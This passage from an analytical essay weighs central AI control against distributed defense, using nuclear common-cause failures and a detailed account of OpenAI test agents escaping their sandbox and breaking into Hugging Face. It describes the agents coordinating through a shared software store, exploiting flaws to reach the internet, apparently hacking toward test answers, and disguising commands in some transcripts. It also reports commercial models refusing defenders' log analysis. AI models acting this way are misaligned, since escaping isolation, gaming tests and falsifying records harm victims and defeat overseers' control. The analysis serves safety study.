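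An AI control regime leaves more room for this kind of doubt, because many of the powers that would entrench a ruler also seem necessary for safety. Monitoring designed to find someone building a biological weapon can also find someone organizing a strike, and a rule that only one project may train the most capable models leaves the rule's critics without any of their own. Voters could reasonably support both measures, but the measures would be much harder to undo once the government also had police and soldiers that could not refuse an order.

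## What layers of internal safeguards prevent and what they miss

Few control regimes would rely on one safeguard. A laboratory guarding a dangerous model might vet its staff, keep the model's machines off the internet, watch its network for intruders, and divide its systems so that a break-in to one does not give access to the others. Engineers call this layering defense in depth. It makes a total failure less likely, but how much less depends on what each layer does and whether one event can defeat several at once.

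### Three kinds of layer

Some layers, such as locks, passwords, staff vetting and the filters that make an AI refuse dangerous requests, prevent breaches. In the earlier model, these layers lower λ, the rate at which failures occur.

Alarms, logs and audits don't keep anyone out, but they help defenders detect a breach sooner and act while the damage can still be repaired. If somebody responds to the alarm, faster detection shortens failures and lowers q, the share of failures that are permanent.

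Other layers, such as separate networks, passwords that expire within hours and limits on outgoing data, restrict how far a breach spreads. They lower s, the share of protection lost, and also lower q if they keep a loss small enough to repair.

As an invented example, suppose attackers make ten serious attempts a year and each kind of layer fails one time in ten, independently of the others. On average, one attempt a year then gets past prevention, one breach a decade also goes unnoticed until it is too late to respond, and one unnoticed breach a century spreads through the whole regime. If every breach counts as a failure and only the last kind is permanent, λ is 1 a year, q is 0.01, and the rate of permanent failure, λq, is 0.01 a year.

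Halving the failure rate of any one kind of layer halves λq, the rate of permanent breaches. Better prevention does this by reducing the number of breaches, and better detection by reducing the share that become permanent, so with better detection alone the regime still suffers a breach every year. Detection also helps little when the harm is immediate, as when a thief has already copied a model's weights.

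### Shared causes

If three layers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But real layers often fail for the same reason. One administrator may hold the passwords to all of them, or one flaw may affect the software they all run.

Nuclear engineers have used the beta-factor model for this problem since the 1970s. It assumes that a share β of each layer's failures comes from causes that defeat every layer at once, and that the rest are independent. If each layer fails with probability Q, the chance that three fail together is approximately

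βQ + [(1 − β)Q]³.

With Q and β both at 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.07 percent. That is more than ten times the figure for fully independent layers, even though nine-tenths of each layer's failures are still independent of the other layers.

Adding a fourth layer would cut the chance that every layer fails together only from 1.07 to 1.01 percent, because the shared causes would defeat it too. Halving β, the share of each layer's failures that come from shared causes, would cut that chance to 0.59 percent. A regime that already has several layers should therefore usually spend its next dollar on making them less alike.

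Nuclear plants have enough equipment failures on record to estimate β. A 1988 guide by Ali Mosleh, Karl Fleming and colleagues, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, gives typical values from American reactors. The last column of the table applies them to three layers that each fail one time in ten, far more often than the real equipment does.

| Equipment | β | Chance that three such layers fail together |
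|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary feedwater pumps | 3% | 0.39% |
| Emergency diesel generators | 5% | 0.59% |
| Average of the types studied | 10% | 1.07% |
| Reactor trip breakers | 19% | 1.95% |

Trip breakers cut the power that holds up a reactor's control rods, so the rods drop and stop the reaction. On February 25, 1983, both breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open automatically, largely because of poor maintenance. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. The manual switch worked because it also triggered a different mechanism on the breakers. Investigators found that the automatic system had failed in the same way three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had happened to use the manual switch at almost the same moment.

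*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations* (Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 1998) later refined these estimates with a model that can separate causes that defeat two components from causes that defeat three or more. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database of shared failures, which it used to study why diesel generators failed together between 1980 and 2000. AI developers have no comparable record, so any β for AI safeguards is a guess.

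Layers of AI safeguards could easily fail together more often than pumps and breakers in a nuclear plant, because an intelligent attacker will search for the one flaw or password that opens several layers. Buying from different suppliers may not help much. The NRC advises analysts generally not to treat sufficiently different components as one common-cause group, but it warns that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. Similarly, two AI monitors from different companies may miss the same attack if the companies trained them on similar data.

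### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On March 28, 1979, pumps that supplied cooling water failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room led operators to think the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before someone closed a backup valve, and about half the core melted.

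Prevention and detection had both failed, but the containment building largely held. Its thick concrete shell kept in nearly all the radioactive material and withstood a hydrogen burn that afternoon. Some gas escaped, mainly through pipes to a neighboring building. The NRC estimates that the two million people living nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, roughly a sixth of a chest X-ray. The reactor never ran again, and the cleanup took 14 years and cost about $1 billion. But the failure did little harm to the public, because the shell worked whether or not the operators understood what had gone wrong.

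At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, one event defeated layers of all three kinds. An earthquake on March 11, 2011, cut off outside power, and 12 emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and left only one of them supplying power. If the generators failed independently, each with a one in 50 chance, the chance of all 12 failing would be far below one in a billion billion. But most of them stood in basements near the sea. Two others stayed dry, but the plant lost their power because water ruined the equipment that distributed it.

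The flood also disabled batteries, so operators at some reactors lost their instruments and could not tell how much water covered the fuel. Without power, they struggled to open the vents that relieve pressure in the containment vessels. Three cores melted, the vessels leaked, and well over 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

The generator that kept working was air-cooled and stood on higher ground, so it lacked the weakness the other eleven shared. It let operators shut down reactors 5 and 6 safely. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the site, but it had not raised its defenses.

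### How OpenAI's agents got out

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can attack flawed software. OpenAI describes the breach in a technical report published on August 26. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

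OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It relied on isolation instead. The agents ran in sealed environments (sandboxes) without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart from one another, but they could all fetch programs from one internal software store.

The separation between agents and the barrier between them and the internet both depended on the store being secure, although they appeared independent. Agents defeated the separation by leaving messages for one another in the store, and they reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it.

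Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices over six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a similar group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

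Faulty test questions helped trigger this. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. When agents could not succeed honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. Hugging Face believes they broke in to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Either way, no outsider attacked OpenAI, so safeguards against hackers and disloyal staff would not have applied.

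### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's detection layers had produced several warnings by then. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

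In early July the agents' traffic crashed the software store. On July 5 responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. That day they shut the store down, canceled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and on July 8 agents got onto the internet again through a different flaw.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. That is a little harsh on the July 5 response, which quickly fixed the software problem that responders had identified. But the agents using that software were learning to work together, and OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet realize that the agents were communicating or understand why it mattered.

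Several alarms are not independent safeguards if the people who receive them share a mistaken assumption. Suppose each of three alerts has a 70 percent chance of making staff stop a test. If staff judge each alert independently, the chance that the test continues after all three is 0.3³, or about 3 percent. If they judge all three by the same belief about whether the behavior that triggered them is harmless, the chance is 30 percent.

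OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the responders of June 27 would have needed a reason to let the run continue. The company also says that its new monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitors on an attack it already understood, and Wijk and colleagues did not review its fixes.

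### Who noticed and how long attribution took

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate serious security signals from routine ones, detected the attack, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents had entered its production systems on Saturday, July 11. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

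*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, in which the last action the company recovered took place on July 13. Hugging Face had intervened to stop the intrusion, but that may not be the only reason it ended. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, and they do not know why.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible or which model the attacker had used. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's own systems, where agents were attacking internal infrastructure. On July 20 investigators following up on that alert found stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them during its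 response, and that OpenAI's software store appeared in its own evidence.

Attribution took nine days from the first entry into Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly named its models on July 21, five days after the disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. OpenAI's monitoring never identified the outside attack directly. If the agents had left OpenAI's internal systems alone after July 13, the company might have taken much longer to discover the attack.

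Identifying the source of the attack also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. A government or criminal group that recognized its own agents in a victim's announcement would probably have said nothing. Schneier points out that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. For five days, the public could not have ruled out that such a model was responsible.

### How far the breach spread

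OpenAI reports that agents inside Hugging Face got past barriers between systems, going from running code in one processing unit to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 processing units, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform.

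The damage was much smaller than that access would have allowed. The only customer content that agents reached was five datasets apparently connected to the tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or applications. Agents submitted a draft change to a private code repository, but nobody merged it. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they also broke into four accounts on four other online services.

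Some barriers worked, such as when the system denied access to an agent running on GPT-5.6 that tried to read more of its secrets. But the agents' goal of passing a test probably limited the damage more than the barriers did. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Forlini that whenever an agent used a destructive cloud command, it ran the command only as a simulation. An attacker with the same access who wanted to sabotage the models that other companies download would have behaved differently.

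By the earlier measure, the share of protection lost was small, since nobody outside OpenAI gained use of its models. The incident is good evidence that a serious breach can be partial, but weaker evidence that layers of safeguards made it so.

### When one safeguard hindered another

Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first asked leading commercial AI models to read the log; according to Forlini, these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

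The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. It says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log on the company's own systems, which would have mattered even if the commercial models had done the work.

A safeguard meant to prevent attacks had slowed down the people responding to one. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost, and since the agents had stopped by July 13, the refusals may have delayed its understanding of the attack more than its defense. During an ongoing attack, the same delay could allow more damage. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. A developer could also approve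 incident responders in advance and relax its filters for them, though attackers would then have a reason to steal that access.

### Repairs and what they missed

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI stopped the tests on July 20, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut off the research environment's access to the software store. By July 23 it had shut down every system it knew of that used that model family, but on July 29 it found one more version running. It encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. OpenAI could do this because the model ran on its own machines.

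The first repair, on July 5 and 6, was incomplete. OpenAI erased the agents' messages and closed the flaw they had used, but it had trained the research model while agents could still reach the message board and the internet. Its later review found that the model had tried to probe its surroundings more often during one training run because some of these attempts had earned rewards. Rebuilding the store could not remove what the model had learned, and its agents soon built a new message board.

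Stolen keys also remained usable after the attack on Hugging Face. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. If defenders remove an intruder but miss a key, another intruder may use it within days.

The records may not be fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, agents had in places made it look as if they had run a different command. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may concern different records, but investigators would be least likely to find tampering that succeeded.

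The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyze most of the transcripts because there were too many to read. They saw no sign that it misled them, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule it out. A model that checks other instances of itself is not an independent safeguard, and a regime that used one model for both its work and its monitoring would have this problem permanently.

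### Layers under a single authority

OpenAI had good reason to turn off its filters, since a developer cannot know how dangerous a model is without testing it unfiltered. But the same company decided whether the filters ran, how strictly to isolate the agents, which alarms to take seriously and when to resume testing. A central control regime could likewise have many layers of safeguards and still give one office the power to disable them all.

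An authority that can switch off every safeguard is a shared cause of failure, and adding layers does not reduce that risk. Suppose that in a given year, three independent layers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of all failing, and the authority over them has a 2 percent chance of switching them all off, whether through misjudgment, pressure or malice. The chance of losing all three is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 percent. With a hundred layers, it would still be at least 2 percent.

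OpenAI now recommends independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation. These would make it harder for an agent to defeat every safeguard through one piece of software, but they would not constrain managers who controlled all of them. A layer constrains managers only if it is physically hard to remove, like the concrete at Three Mile Island, or if somebody else owns it. Hugging Face's monitoring worked partly because nobody at OpenAI could switch it off or dismiss its alerts.

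A regime could build in this kind of separation by letting any one of three bodies halt a dangerous test, but requiring all three to agree before switching off a safeguard. If each body wrongly agreed 2 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would do so about eight times in a million. The arrangement would also cause more needless stops. If each body wrongly halted 5 percent of tests, about 14 percent would be stopped needlessly, and a developer racing its rivals would press to change the rule.

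The calculation also assumes that the three bodies answer to different people. If one ruler came to control all three, the chance of wrongly disabling the safeguards would be the same as if one body decided alone.

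## What partial and recoverable failure does to the case for distributed defense

Several of the cases above support premise 1, that a central regime can fail. The conclusion that many weaker defenses are safer also depends on the failure being total (premise 2) and permanent (premise 3).

The earlier invented figures show how much the conclusion depends on premises 2 and 3. Expected harm is 100 units a year without a regime and 20 with one. The regime fails on average once per 50 years of working time, and a recoverable failure lasts five years on average. A partial failure removes a quarter of whatever protection is in place.

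| Kind of failure | Expected harm in year 50 |
|---|---|
| Total and permanent | 71 |
| Partial and permanent | 38 |
| Total but recoverable | 27 |
| Partial and recoverable | 22 |

In the top row, the regime has a 63 percent chance of failing by year 50, which gives 0.632 × 100 + 0.368 × 20, or about 71. In the second row, each failure leaves three-quarters of the protection in place, so on average 78 percent of it remains. In the bottom two rows, the regime is in a failed state about 9 percent of the time.

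Suppose distributed defense holds harm at 50 units a year. By year 50, it would be the better choice if central failures are total and permanent, but the worse choice in the other three cases. Even in the worst case, the central regime would do better for the first 23 years. Someone who gives up premises 2 and 3 can still prefer distributed defense, but only by claiming that it works almost as well as a central regime that hasn't failed.

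### The break-even rule

Expected harm does not distinguish recoverable disasters from permanent ones, but many people in this debate care most about permanent losses. If only permanent loss counts, the better arrangement is the one with the lower λq, the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that are permanent.

If a central regime has 0.02 failures a year and a tenth of them are permanent, it can expect 0.002 permanent failures a year. A distributed defense might have one serious failure every year, because somebody is always running old software or ignoring a warning. It does better than the central regime only if fewer than 1 in 500 of its failures are permanent. If 1 in 100 are permanent, the distributed defense has a 39 percent chance of a permanent failure within 50 years, compared with 9.5 percent for the central regime. If only 1 in 5,000 are, its chance falls to 1 percent.

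The rule counts all permanent losses as equally bad. Someone who thinks an endless tyranny would be three times as bad as the worst permanent failure of distributed defense should triple the central regime's figure to 0.006. Distributed defense would then break even at about 1 permanent failure in 167.

Nobody can confirm by counting cases that only a tiny share of failures are permanent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the share is below 1 in 500 would take about 1,500 failures, none of them permanent. Both sides therefore have to argue about what could make a failure permanent.

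### Published weights cannot be withdrawn

The clearest irreversible step in distributed defense is publishing a model's weights. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have no effective way to update an open-weight model's safeguards, and that retraining on a small dataset can break the ones it came with. A regime that instead holds a model back this year can still publish it next year.

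The value of waiting depends on what people learn in the meantime. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous enough that publishing it would do 100 units of harm, and that publishing it a year early would bring 4 units of benefit. If a year of testing is certain to reveal any danger, waiting avoids 10 units of expected harm and gives up 4 units of benefit. If the tests would catch the danger only three times in ten, waiting avoids 3 units of expected harm, which is less than the benefit it gives up. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin raised a similar point by asking people who want to pause AI or restrict access to it what they would use the extra time for.

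The irreversible part of distributed defense is giving everyone powerful general-purpose models to run for themselves. Much of distributed defense does not involve this step. A city can take out air filters that don't work, and a software company can replace a bad patch. Even after the models are released, as with stolen weights, defenders can reduce the harm by fixing the flaws that the models are used to exploit.

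### Whether a regime would loosen its control

Advocates of distribution can reply that the option to loosen central control is useless if the people in charge never use it. Congress took 40 years to end the airline board's control of routes and fares. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, it reserved the right to reimpose them. Buterin adds that people who would accept their own government controlling the world should imagine a major government chosen at random, since foreigners would have no say in which one it was.

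There is some evidence that a central controller of AI would share access to it. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that more than 200 companies and governments had access by early June. But Anthropic earns money from each new customer and expected its rivals to catch up soon. A government monopoly would have neither of these reasons to share access.

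A law could make control lapse unless legislators renew it, as Congress did with Section 215 of the Patriot Act. If an unjustified regime had a 70 percent chance of surviving each vote, it would have a 17 percent chance of surviving five. An expiry date works only while the legislature can vote freely and officials obey the result, so it is much more useful against bureaucratic inertia than against a ruler who has captured the courts and the police.

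### Cheap weapons against many defenders

The main objection to distributed defense is that some weapons may be too cheap to make and too hard to stop. The online essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that advanced AI could help people design cheap, extremely destructive weapons, and that more people will be able to build such AI as the cost of training it falls each year. Defenders would have to guard against every such weapon, because an attacker needs only one that works. Launching two pandemics at once, for example, is much cheaper than preparing for several. The essay concludes that governments must get the most capable AI first and use their lead to keep dangerous abilities from everyone else.

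The essay claims that spending on defense has to grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while spending on attack grows only linearly. It gives no calculation, and the claim looks too strong. If each of 50 threats needs its own defense, defending against all of them costs roughly 50 times as much as defending against one. But reliability is a real problem. If each defense independently works 99 percent of the time, the chance that all 50 hold against an attacker who tries everything is only about 60 percent.

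The number of groups that could attack matters just as much. Suppose 10,000 groups could cause a permanent catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year. That makes 0.1 attempts a year, so defenders would have to stop 98 percent of them to match the central regime's 0.002 permanent failures a year. With a million such groups, defenders would have to stop 99.98 percent of attempts.

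Buterin argues that the balance between attack and defense depends on what people choose to build. He applied this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons. He objects that the scenario lets the strongest AI transform the world's industry within a few years while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. If technology moves that fast, less capable AIs could also fit buildings with air filters and sensors. In computer security, he expects defenders to win in the end, because AI could help them write software with practically no exploitable flaws.

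His answer works best against threats that the same defense can cover. Suppose each person with a new virus would infect three others. Air filters that cut transmission by 40 percent and home tests that cut it by half would reduce that number to 0.9 (3 × 0.6 × 0.5), so the outbreak would shrink even though neither measure is perfect. The filters would also work on a second virus at no extra cost, which weakens the example of two simultaneous pandemics.

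Distributed defense works less well against the essay's example of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might not recognize them, and existing antibiotics might not work. Filters could protect people indoors but not forests or crops. One such weapon would be enough to make the objection correct, even if defenders handled every other threat well. Buterin partly concedes the timing problem, since his pause button is meant to give defenses time to catch up.

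Cheap weapons are a problem for central control too. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about three chips in ten years. A regime would then have to watch everyone who owned a few chips, or stop research on algorithms everywhere. The essay acknowledges that enforcement becomes more invasive and less effective as AI spreads, and for that reason argues that governments should act early. Acting early does not solve the problem if the computing power needed keeps falling afterwards.

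Controls on a weapon's physical ingredients would last longer than controls on AI. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for and who they are, however cheap AI becomes. The objection therefore supports tight central control over a few dangerous materials and services more than it supports one authority over all advanced AI.

The author also thinks most people might be fine under such an authority, because a few mildly generous rulers could cheaply give everyone a comfortable life. A commenter replied that many people want power over others more than they want to be kind. The commenter argued that ordinary people won political rights because firearms let a peasant kill a knight, so cheap weapons that can hurt the powerful are a good thing. The commenter is right that relying on rulers' goodwill leaves everyone else without protection, but an engineered virus can't be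 aimed at the powerful the way a gun can, and it would kill ordinary people too.

### Recovery needs capable people outside the regime

Even if most central failures are partial and recoverable, the best remaining argument for distribution is that recovery may depend on outsiders, because the people running a failed regime may be unable or unwilling to fix it. Browser makers repaired the damage at DigiNotar, and Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused to help. If one project held all the capable models and employed everyone who understood them, nobody outside could help it recover.

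A regime can therefore reduce failures overall and still make permanent failure more likely. Suppose the regime with 0.02 failures a year, 10% of them permanent, takes every strong model away from outsiders. Thefts become harder and failures fall to 0.01 a year, but fewer people can notice or repair them, so the permanent share rises to 30%. Permanent failures then rise from 0.002 to 0.003 a year. If the regime equipped outsiders instead, failures might rise to 0.03 a year while the permanent share fell to 4%, which would mean 0.0012 permanent failures a year. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a regime's designers should consider how each restriction affects repair as well as theft.

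Outsiders who rely on hosted models can lose access just when they need it. In June 2026 the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access to Mythos Preview because of an American order. If the American government had been the source of the danger, Europeans relying on that model would have had to manage without it. Models on their own machines would have kept working, but the regime could not have recalled those copies if the Europeans had misused them or let them be stolen.

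One compromise is to let outsiders keep models that are somewhat behind the best. They already have open-weight models, which lag by a few months. Such models may be good enough to analyze a break-in or check a regulator's claims, though perhaps not to resist someone who has misused the strongest model. Another compromise is to give guarded copies of the best models to several institutions, such as an allied government and a technical office that serves the legislature. But each added custodian is another target for theft. If five custodians each have an independent 1 percent chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is nearly 5 percent.

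Political recovery has so far not needed AI. South Korea's legislators ended martial law with a vote, and Edward Snowden exposed government surveillance by giving documents to newspapers. Against capture and abuse, spreading legal power and information may therefore matter more than spreading AI models, at least while governments still depend on people who can refuse orders.

### Equipping many defenders from one center

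Vetted access is meant to combine the two approaches by letting many defenders use the model while one owner keeps the weights. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest public test. When it launched the project, Anthropic conceded that no organization could solve these security problems alone, and offered participants up to $100 million in free use.

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing and a second program into a single program with three tiers, which Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The broadest tier, Defense Access, includes regional hospitals, city utilities, volunteer programmers and individual researchers with a record of finding flaws. Red Team Access lets organizations stage authorized attacks to test their defenses. Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions and is for organizations that test systems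 such as power grids and flight software.

Anthropic tested the tiers with simulated multistage attacks. The public model blocked every attempt at the first request. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50, while Red Team Access blocked none and completed 34. A filter can evidently separate much defensive work from attack. But if each attempt had an independent 8 percent chance of getting past the Defense Access filter, an impostor who tried ten times would have a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To prevent that, Anthropic would have to notice the failed attempts and close the account.

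The company can also share the model's output without sharing the model. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic considers direct, unrestricted access the riskiest arrangement and thinks the risk drops sharply when users receive only a patch or a security alert. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available inside Claude Security, the company's tool for scanning and repairing code. A hospital that gets a patch this way is protected without receiving a hacking tool, but it also becomes more dependent on the supplier.

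### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic's May 22 progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within weeks. The networking company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. By July the partners' total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, added 5,500 by October.

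Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches, or about 7 percent of the flaws found, based on figures from 33 organizations. The true share is probably higher, because fewer than half of the partners surveyed said how many flaws they had patched.

Outsiders can check some of the results for open-source software in a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings and 217 fixes by November 2. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, calls this a "staggering failure."

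That comparison is too harsh, because the larger number apparently includes suspected flaws that nobody has checked. Anthropic (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or possible flaw that its model reports before review. It is fairer to compare the fixes with the flaws that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers of open-source projects. In September it had reported about 2,300 and the ledger listed 202 fixes, or 9 percent, according to figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers.

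Even 421 fixes in five months would be few, and some of the reports were less valuable than Anthropic suggested. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer scanning service, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to finish reviewing the other nine. After the May report, Schneier had objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not explain.

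The main obstacle was human labor. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. Better tools therefore help dispersed defenders much less when nobody has the time or authority to act on what the tools find. Anthropic has since announced a $35 million fund for open-source security and said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

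Slow repair is becoming more dangerous. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports Anthropic research in which Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws into working attacks within hours instead of weeks. Someone with a similar model could attack users who haven't yet installed a patch almost as soon as it appears. A list of unrepaired flaws is also a target for thieves. In May Anthropic had a list of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers. A thief who copied it would have had something like the NSA's hacking tools, with no patches available for many of the flaws.

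So far attackers have made little use of these discoveries. VulnCheck has linked 442 publicly cataloged flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers have exploited only two of them. It takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But defenders heard about most of these flaws first, so the number may be low partly because early warning works. We can't tell from it what attackers would have done with the model.

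Glasswing has given defenders a head start, but they have used only part of it. By November they had had access to Mythos Preview for seven months, about as long as open-weight models usually take to catch up in hacking skills. Restricting access for longer would give maintainers more time, and more money and staff would help them use the time they have.

### Who chooses the defenders

Vetted access gives the company that grants it a new kind of power. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and Axios reports that the leading AI companies are deciding which defenders get the best tools. A security firm without access may lose customers to a rival that has it. Anthropic and the U.S. government jointly review applicants for the Specialized tier, so an official who wanted to punish a company or a foreign country could try to keep it out.

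Anthropic suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run such work. That would reduce one company's influence, and an appeals process could protect applicants from arbitrary refusal. But if the body depended on Anthropic for the model, the company or its government could still shut the program down. Access to models from several companies, preferably in different countries, would do more to reduce that risk.

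### Teaching defenders to attack

Zhuo and colleagues go further and argue that defenders need AI built specifically for attack. They reason that human hackers are scarce, so criminals have concentrated on valuable targets or used crude automated attacks on everyone else. An AI agent can tailor an attack to each of thousands of small targets. If an attempt costs $1 and a successful one brings in $2,000, attacking pays even if only one attempt in a thousand works. Defenders who test their systems with the same kind of agent can find out which flaws an attacker would use.

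Zhuo and colleagues do not propose giving such agents to everyone. Developers would train the agents inside audited test networks, then use what they learned to build separate agents that can only defend. This is another mixed design, in which only a few people handle the dangerous tool but many benefit from it. The design fits the threat that Zhuo and colleagues have in mind, which is criminals who want money and have limited staff. Their proposal leaves out attacks by states, which can spend months on one target.

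The test networks would have to contain the attack agents, and the record is not encouraging. Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of this kind of skill and broke into Hugging Face. A distributed defense that depends on a few laboratories to train attack agents would also carry some of the risks of central control, including theft of the agents. Defensive agents would need real limits too, because finding a flaw in one's own software takes much the same skill as finding one in someone else's. If a defensive agent were stolen and could run without its owner's filters, it might soon be used for attacks.
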